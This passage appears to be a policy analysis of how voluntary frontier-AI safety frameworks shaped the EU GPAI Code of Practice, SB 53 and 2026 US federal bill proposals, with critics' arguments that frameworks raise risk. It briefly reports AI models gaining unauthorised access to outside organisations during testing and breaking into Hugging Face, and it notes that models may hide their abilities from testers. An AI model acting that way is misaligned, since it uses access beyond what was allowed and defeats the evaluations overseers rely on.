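The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

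The European Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers where those are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the first formal requests went out on 24 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them and that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, infers that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Code would also be a standard for judging companies that rejected it, including Meta.

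The most serious inquiries concern OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's disclosure, also in July, that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies and that formal investigations could open that month.

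The safety chapter makes companies report a serious cybersecurity breach, which it defines to include cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Unlike SB 53, it sets no threshold of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But the European rules may not apply to these incidents. Lawyers contest how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). AI Frontiers also notes that the Act covers only models on the EU market, which excludes those a company uses solely for its own research.

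The Commission's powers come from the Act, so it would probably have asked about the incidents whatever the Code said. Counting the inquiries as an effect of voluntary frameworks would be a mistake.

The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chapter's chairs had supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff. Uuk recounts that in November three civil society groups and their allies warned European leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

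### How much companies were already doing

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares the third draft of the Code with what AI companies had already published. For each measure under all sixteen commitments in the draft's safety and security section, it collects relevant excerpts from the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. Most of the measures have excerpts from at least five companies.

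An excerpt can be relevant to a measure without showing that the company would satisfy it. For example, a framework's promise to test each model for biological dangers is relevant to a measure on testing, but the measure might also require methods, staff and time that the company has never provided. Stelling and colleagues say that their findings are not a judgement about legal compliance. The final chapter also has ten commitments instead of sixteen, so the result doesn't transfer exactly to the text that companies signed.

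CSET concluded that the final chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". It cites reviews that found weak risk management at nearly every company, almost no defined limits on acceptable risk, and substantial testing for large-scale dangers at fewer than half of the companies examined. This is compatible with the Oxford result, because if five of thirteen companies have written something relevant to a measure, most have not, and the five may do less than the measure requires.

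Even a perfect match would show only that the measure and the company's practice are compatible. As in California, the drafters might have consulted the same experts as the companies or reached the same obvious answer on their own. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a measure came from company frameworks. Suppose also that the chance of a match is 95% if it did and 80% if it came from somewhere else (both numbers are invented). Finding a match should then raise the investigator's estimate only to about 54%.

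A match is more useful as evidence that a measure is feasible, but the excerpts can't show whether the drafters or the Commission ever used it that way.

### Risk tiers and the safeguards attached to them

The chapter's measure on systemic risk tiers has the clearest precedent. A company must define these tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its model has not reached. Its framework must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published very similar combinations of capability thresholds and safeguards before the drafters started work.

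The dates are therefore consistent with the claim that the drafters borrowed from those companies, but do not prove it. They are also consistent with the drafters borrowing from the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which contain much the same promise. Existing frameworks may have influenced those commitments too, so the idea could have reached the Code from a company even if the drafters never read that company's policy.

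Even here, the chapter goes further than many frameworks. Companies must define tiers for four dangers, which they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so as a signatory Anthropic must address them elsewhere. Companies must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and leave a safety margin in case tests failed to draw out a model's abilities.

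A signatory to the Code may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary pledge to pause, but it remained bound by this requirement. Each company still decides what is acceptable, though it has to justify its criteria.

The Code of Practice lets a company update its framework, provided that it records how and why in a changelog, keeps the framework at least state-of-the-art, and gives the new version to the AI Office within five business days. CSET argues that defining the tiers in advance stops a company from adjusting its tolerance for risk just before a release, but the Code deters this without prohibiting it. A company could still raise a tier because its new model was about to cross it, though it would have to explain the change to a regulator.

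### Estimates of probability and harm

Risk estimation has much less precedent. Companies have mostly compared test results with thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the chapter also requires them to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. Henry Papadatos, writing in AI Frontiers, calls this a major advance on company practice. He contributed feedback to the Code, and two of the people behind the Oxford study gave him comments on the article, so his view is not wholly independent.

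The risk from a model can change even when its abilities do not. If, to use invented numbers, 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model, the company's filters stop 95% of them, and 1% of the rest succeed, the expected number of successful attempts is 200 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year. If attackers then find a way around the filters so that only half are stopped, the expected number rises to 1 a year. The risk is ten times as high, although the model's ability and its position relative to a capability threshold are the same.

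To make such an estimate, a company has to work out who might cause harm and what they would need at each step. The chapter also requires this work, which it calls risk modelling. Both exercises were already established outside AI. AI Frontiers cites the US aviation regulator, which accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

The drafters could thus write a demanding requirement without a well-developed company practice to copy, which weakens the idea that they needed frameworks as a template. But they left the requirement flexible. An estimate may be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", which a company could assign with little analysis. The tiers, by contrast, must be measurable. This difference might mean that existing practice lets a regulator be more exact, but it could equally mean that abilities are easier to measure than risks.

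Outside evaluation falls between these two cases. Several companies had already let outsiders test their models, but the companies chose whether and when. Under the chapter, qualified independent evaluators must test a model before it goes on the market. The company can skip this step only if the model is no riskier than one already found acceptable, or if the company searched early for evaluators and could not appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

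### The state-of-the-art clause

The chapter's opening recital says that appropriate measures will often require companies "to adopt at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. Several measures repeat this standard, including those on frameworks, evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation.

The glossary distinguishes the state of the art from best practice. Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Companies could stall best practice if none of them improved their methods, but they couldn't fully control the state of the art, because a university laboratory or an outside evaluator can also advance it.

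This could give a voluntary improvement more force than it would have as a norm, which other companies would have to be persuaded to follow. Anthropic's automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers is a possible example. If the AI Office came to see such systems as state of the art for testing safeguards, other signatories would have to match them or show why something else was good enough. The standard could also rise without a new edition of the Code, which the chairs suggested reviewing about every two years.

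The clause could also discourage companies from improving their safeguards. Suppose a new safeguard costs €20 million a year. A company that introduces it voluntarily can drop it if money runs short, but may have to keep paying for it indefinitely once regulators treat it as state of the art. A company that expects this might not build the safeguard, or might build it and tell as few people as possible. Rivals may also prefer that it stay secret if they expect to have to pay for the same safeguard.

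On the other hand, if only one company adopts the safeguard, it is €20 million a year worse off than its rivals, and that disadvantage disappears if they have to adopt it too. A company that has already solved the technical problems may even gain when others must catch up. The clause is therefore more likely to discourage a company that cares about the absolute cost than one that mainly fears being undercut. The chapter also says that cheaper methods with equal or better results should count as advances, which gives companies a reason to look for them.

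Which effect is larger depends on how the AI Office applies the phrase "state of the art". A strict reading would make companies more reluctant to reveal advances, while a very loose one would let them ignore advances altogether. The office will also have trouble treating a method as state of the art if it knows of it only from one company's confidential report, because the Act requires it to protect trade secrets. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first months of enforcement will influence whether companies take the Code seriously.

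### The Code if no company had published a framework

The AI Act would have produced some kind of code even without voluntary company frameworks. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and it allows the Commission to set common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Negotiators had settled the Act's main terms by December 2023, when Anthropic's framework was less than three months old and OpenAI had not yet published one. The duties in Article 55 are also general enough that they could have been written without a company framework to draw on.

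Without frameworks, the drafters would still have had plenty of other material. The chapter says its list of four dangers takes account of international approaches and a recital in the Act, and it refers companies to a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights. Its rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). That report interprets the rules after the fact, so the resemblance to other industries doesn't prove where the rules came from, and neither would a resemblance to AI companies.

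Voluntary frameworks therefore most plausibly influenced the form of the Code. Without having seen one, the drafters might have written a checklist of tests or set limits on risk, as aviation regulators do. Instead, the Code has each company write its own framework, define its own risk tiers and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, which closely resembles voluntary practice. This approach may have made the Code easier to finish and sign, but it also left companies to decide how much risk to accept.

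Companies had another strong reason to sign: the Code gave them a simpler way to show that they were complying with a law that already applied to them. AI Frontiers points out that the same incentive had brought companies into earlier EU codes, such as the one on disinformation. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that frameworks had persuaded companies.

### What drafts and later revisions could show

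The Commission published three drafts before the final text, so an investigator can see when each measure appeared and how it changed. Companies' written comments would be better evidence of where the measures came from. If a company had proposed wording from its own framework and the next draft adopted it, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the framework was the source. The drafters' notes might provide similar evidence for a measure that no company had proposed.

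Frameworks could also have helped a measure survive even if they were not its source. The Oxford study makes it possible to test this by counting how many companies had a relevant practice for each measure in the third draft, then checking which measures the drafters kept, weakened or removed. If measures with many precedents survived more often than equally expensive measures with few, existing practice probably made them easier to defend.

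Later revisions can also show the Code influencing the companies. OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers exactly those four. SB 53's ten subjects don't include manipulation, so the Code is a much more likely reason for its return. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI also set out in July 2026 how its safety work aligns with the Code. This shows that the Code changed a document, but the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released models without publishing their tiers is a reason to doubt that it changed practice as much.

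Anthropic's Risk Reports are harder to interpret. They rate risks in words such as "low" and appear at least every six months, much as the Code's Model Reports may. Anthropic gave other reasons for introducing the reports, and the resemblance alone doesn't establish whether the Code was also a reason.

The Code should produce better evidence over time. Signatories must record the reason for every change to their frameworks, and those that rely on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method must be able to justify the choice if the AI Office asks. If a company recorded that it adopted a safeguard because a competitor had shown that it worked, that would be strong evidence that one company's voluntary step had raised the standard for another. The AI Office will hold most of these records, so outsiders may have to persuade it to publish at least a summary of why companies changed their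 frameworks.

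## Indirect effects that could raise risk

If frameworks influence officials, rival companies and lawmakers, they may also influence them for the worse. Critics make four main arguments that frameworks do harm this way. The arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### False assurance

Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote as individuals in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they believe that building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Their criticism doesn't depend on that belief. As an argument that frameworks raise risk, it has four steps:

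1. A framework implies that the company understands the dangers of its models and can contain them.
2. Nobody understands the worst dangers well enough to do that.
3. Officials and the public believe the framework.
4. They therefore tolerate development, or forgo rules, that they would otherwise have opposed or demanded.

Collman and colleagues concentrate on the first two steps, inserting words they think are missing from the frameworks' sentences. Where Anthropic wrote that a standard "is appropriate" for its current models, they add "we believe". Where Google DeepMind wrote of models that pose severe risks, they add "we assess to". These additions matter because testers can miss a model's abilities, and a model may hide them.

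Collman and colleagues also object to how the frameworks treat dangers that nobody has identified or understood. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that failing to understand a danger is no reason to think it small. None of the five frameworks provided for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, whereas NASA often publishes such estimates along with the level of risk at which it would stop. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate of the total risk would scare off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether the companies should exist at all, which gives the companies a strong reason not to calculate one.

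A framework that reduces the risks it covers could still raise total risk if it leads an official to drop a planned rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that the dangers a framework lists carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and the dangers it misses carry 3%. An official is ready to impose a rule that would halve both, reducing the total from 5% to 2.5%. The framework's safeguards cut the listed risk by 90%, to 0.2%, and leave the other risk unchanged. If the official still imposes the rule, the total is 1.6%. If the official decides the framework makes the rule unnecessary, the total is 3.2%, higher than the 2.5% with the rule alone. With these numbers, the framework raises expected risk if there is more than a 56% chance that the official drops the rule because of it.

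The third step therefore matters a great deal but has the least support. Collman and colleagues name no official who relaxed after reading a framework. California's legislature read some of the companies' documents and concluded that voluntary reporting was not enough. The companies' leaders have also become much less reassuring. On 2 December 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summed up the leaders' message as admitting that they don't trust themselves to control what they are making. But false assurance could have done most of its harm before 2026, when officials had fewer other warnings. A memo from those years that gave a company's framework as the reason for dropping a proposed rule would be strong evidence of such harm.

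The best reply is that a company without a framework would know just as little and give its critics less to quote. Collman and colleagues could find the gaps because the companies had published the documents. Some gaps have since narrowed, because the EU Code requires companies to estimate risks and Anthropic rates them in its Risk Reports. This reply applies better to specialists than to busy officials, few of whom can check a company's statement that its risk is "low". Such a statement is also more directly reassuring than a list of thresholds.

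### Displacement of stricter law

Legislatures have limited time and patience for any one subject. If a law modelled on frameworks satisfies the demand for action, a stricter bill that would have lowered risk more may never get a vote. The earlier example with two invented laws showed that even a small drop in the stricter law's chance of passing can make the overall effect harmful. A federal law modelled on frameworks can also block stricter state laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can outlast a loss of interest, because states would still be barred from acting even if an incident renewed their interest.

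Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He writes of such laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs: "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." But he denies that the laws crowded out anything better, arguing that the dangers were too poorly defined in 2023 and 2024 for anyone to write good binding rules, and that a bad law might have missed the main risks.

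California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, so more was possible there than Amodei suggests. But Newsom vetoed that bill a year before he signed SB 53, so SB 53 can't have displaced it. Voluntary frameworks could have made the veto easier, and Newsom's advisers would know whether they did. SB 53 also does not seem to have ended California's willingness to regulate AI further. State officials have since proposed much stricter rules, although the hacking incidents of 2026 may have restored a willingness that the law had reduced.

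The evidence that voluntary frameworks could displace stronger state laws through federal preemption is more worrying. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and international rules repeatedly include the same few measures, such as having a safety framework and disclosing it publicly. It suggests that these bills and rules could be a blueprint for a federal law that preempts the states. If Congress passed such a law and added little to those measures, states could demand no more than what companies had already found acceptable.

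Anthropic's own proposals changed a good deal during 2026.

| Proposal | Government power to stop a model | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| June framework | Could block or deter deployment if the risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research was unacceptable | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects |
| Draft bill, leaked in October | Could block release or use only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and only with a court order | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department but need no licence |
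| Amodei's November outline | Could block training or release | Independent auditors, and evaluators embedded in the companies |

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the June framework went further than a proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier, which did not let the evaluator block a deployment. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would have covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations at companies with large AI revenues or research budgets.

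The October draft was much weaker. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that Politico obtained the draft and noted that its language mirrored California's AI laws, including SB 53. The draft's figures of 50 people and $1 billion come close to SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. California had used that definition to decide what companies must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft used its figures to limit when the government could stop a model. This is the clearest sign so far of how a mild law could make a later one less ambitious, though the figures came from the statute, not a company's voluntary framework.

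Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could forestall stronger regulation, and that it arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which House members Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Both would preempt state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. To block a model, the federal Commerce Department would have to persuade a court that owed no deference to its judgement. The court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators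 or define what made a model safe.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft after the backlash. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to offering such a text as a template or anchor at all. The objection is reasonable because legislators usually bargain down from the first serious text they receive, and few will ask for more than a leading safety-minded company does.

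### Amodei's November proposal

On 30 November, Amodei outlined five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace AI development more generally. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before its new model could help build a successor, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits.

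He also moved away from the October draft on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice woefully inadequate.

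The proposal shows that Anthropic could support transparency laws and still seek further regulation later. It fits the view that voluntary frameworks helped prepare for such regulation. In June, Amodei had described transparency as a first stage, in which companies' disclosures would provide the evidence for precise rules later. The embedded evaluators he now wants the law to require also began as a voluntary practice.

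But Amodei gives other reasons for his change of mind. In June, he cited the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) also cited the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Frameworks may have helped companies recognise and describe these dangers, but on this account they did not create the will to act on them. A chief executive's public account of his motives is weak evidence, though, since Anthropic could also gain from rules that bind its rivals.

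The proposal is a long way from becoming law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning the industry would bend regulation to its own advantage. He had argued in September that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. If Congress passes nothing, the work frameworks did to prepare for a federal law will not have lowered risk.

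The length of the wait in the plan offers an unusually clean test of whether voluntary practice limits what the law requires. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. If Congress settled on about 14 days and the drafters cited Anthropic's practice in their notes as the reason, voluntary practice would have limited the law. A wait of 60 days or more would suggest that it had not.

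Other observations would help to separate the two readings:

- **Preemption.** A federal law that required frameworks and little else, and barred states from going further, would support displacement. A law that built on SB 53's reports and left states free would support the view that frameworks prepared the ground.
- **Timing between incidents.** If support for strict bills fell after a state passed a transparency law, and fell further than in similar states without one, the law probably used up some political will. Support that rose only after a hacking incident would say little about frameworks.
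- **Legislators' reasons.** A sponsor who dropped a strict bill because "we already have a law" would be good evidence of displacement. An amendment that cited companies' disclosures as grounds for a tougher rule would be good evidence against it.

### Diversion of effort

Oliver Habryka, who had criticised how Anthropic presented its old pause commitment, made a broader complaint in the online debate about the February 2026 revision. About three years earlier, people worried about catastrophic AI risk had to decide what to ask of governments. Habryka and others wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and to seek limits on the computing power used for training. Others thought it was too early to advocate a slowdown and backed evaluations to detect dangerous abilities, along with commitments about how companies would respond if any were found.

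Focusing on evaluations and conditional commitments, rather than on arguing for a slowdown, raised risk only if four conditions hold. First, this work took much of the available talent and money. Second, a good part of those resources would otherwise have gone to arguing for a slowdown. Third, those arguments would have achieved something. Fourth, what they achieved would have been worth more than what the evaluations achieved.

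Habryka estimates that about 60% of talent and funding moved to plans of this kind. Another participant thought this overstated the shift, because many researchers were still working to understand or prevent misalignment. The same participant said that METR and Apollo Research, Habryka's main examples, had substantially moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier.

A member of METR's staff disputed the claim about talent, saying that only two or three current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic replied that they recognized about half the names on the staff list from years in AI safety, and listed fourteen people who would probably have worked on a related project otherwise. The staff member answered that several of the fourteen had been students, part-time contractors or grantmakers, or did not do technical work. By then the staff member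 had corrected an overstatement in the original claim, but still denied that METR had greatly reduced the supply of technical talent.

The two sides counted different things, and neither count settles Habryka's point. A campaign to slow AI would have needed organisers, lawyers and people who could talk to legislators, so previous technical work is a poor guide to who might have joined. Funders' records from 2023 and 2024 would be more useful. If funders turned down competent proposals for such campaigns because they preferred evaluations, that would support the claim that frameworks diverted effort. If they received few proposals, they had no obvious way to spend the money on a campaign instead.

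Karnofsky replies by questioning whether a campaign could have worked. He accepts that there was far less political will to slow AI "as needed to make it safe" than he had hoped, and that this made some of the frameworks' original aims look untenable. But he thinks this is even stronger evidence against asking for an immediate slowdown, because he had seen almost no momentum for that or for limits on the size of training runs.

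Habryka answered that he had never expected much support. He estimated that support in early 2026 was close to or slightly above his middle forecast from 2023. He would have valued an early, short pause mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. Another critic argued that political will depends partly on what the companies do, and that Anthropic's leaders could have increased it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. If so, weak support is partly a result of the strategy Karnofsky was defending, so it isn't independent evidence that the alternative would have failed.

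Support for slowing grew quickly later in the year. In July, more than 1,100 AI workers asked the US government to help pace the technology, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Karnofsky had acknowledged that the political environment might change, and his description of it was out of date within seven months.

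That doesn't show that a campaign in 2023 would have succeeded. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Habryka would also ideally have halted late, once models had roughly the abilities he expects them to have in early 2027. The two therefore disagree more about whether advocates had to start years in advance than about when a slowdown would be most useful.

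Some of the effort that went into evaluations now supports the case for slowing down. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace development, and METR is already doing this work at Anthropic. This is good evidence that the effort wasn't wasted, though too much of it may still have gone to one plan.

Some supporters of the original strategy now consider the case for it weaker. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that the case for frameworks had always depended heavily on them becoming regulation, that this had become extremely unlikely, and that people should now give the case less weight. The proposals of late 2026 make that judgement look premature, although Congress has not passed any of them.

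### Lost trust

People relied on Anthropic's commitment to pause. Now that the company has dropped it, they may discount the next promise from Anthropic or a rival. This raises risk if the company making that promise would have kept it, but others won't act unless they believe it. For example, a company might refuse to slow down because it wrongly expects its competitors to cheat.

As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a company is reliable. A reliable company keeps 90% of its costly promises, and an unreliable one keeps 20%. The observer initially sees a 69% chance that the company will keep a given promise. After one broken promise, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the company is reliable to about 23%, and the chance that it will keep the next promise to about 36%. If the observer applies the same lesson to every AI company, one withdrawal can weaken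 unrelated commitments.

Anthropic had already loosened its commitments before the February revision. In 2025, Collman and colleagues noticed that the company no longer promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Few people expected a pause by the time Anthropic dropped the main commitment. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and the probability was close to zero by April 2026.

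Karnofsky's best reply is that people are better off knowing the truth. He thinks companies were not going to pause alone regardless of the old wording, so the revision corrected a false belief held by regulators and others. He has asked for specific examples of people who made important plans because of the promise, and says he has seen few. On this view, a loss of trust in voluntary commitments could lower risk by strengthening the case for legislation.

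The reply is convincing about the old commitment, which people trusted too much, but less so about later ones, because people who feel misled can become too suspicious. A company that admits a change in advance, as Anthropic did, should lose less trust than one that hides it, but the critics' anger shows that it still loses some.

So far, there is little sign that the withdrawal prevented cooperation. Anthropic's main rivals backed a slower pace in September, though publicly endorsing an idea is easy. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, found the company defending itself in October, but the bill's contents are enough to explain that. Amodei's plan also relies less on trust than the old policy did, since outside evaluators would check whether companies kept their commitments.

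Anthropic's latest voluntary steps will be a better test. Besides the 14-day wait, it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. An investigator could ask officials and rival companies how likely Anthropic is to keep to these limits, and how likely a developer that has never withdrawn such a promise is to keep a similar one. If they trust Anthropic less and cite the February revision, the withdrawal did lasting damage to its credibility. If they distrust both equally, the investigator would need to know how much they trusted such promises before February.
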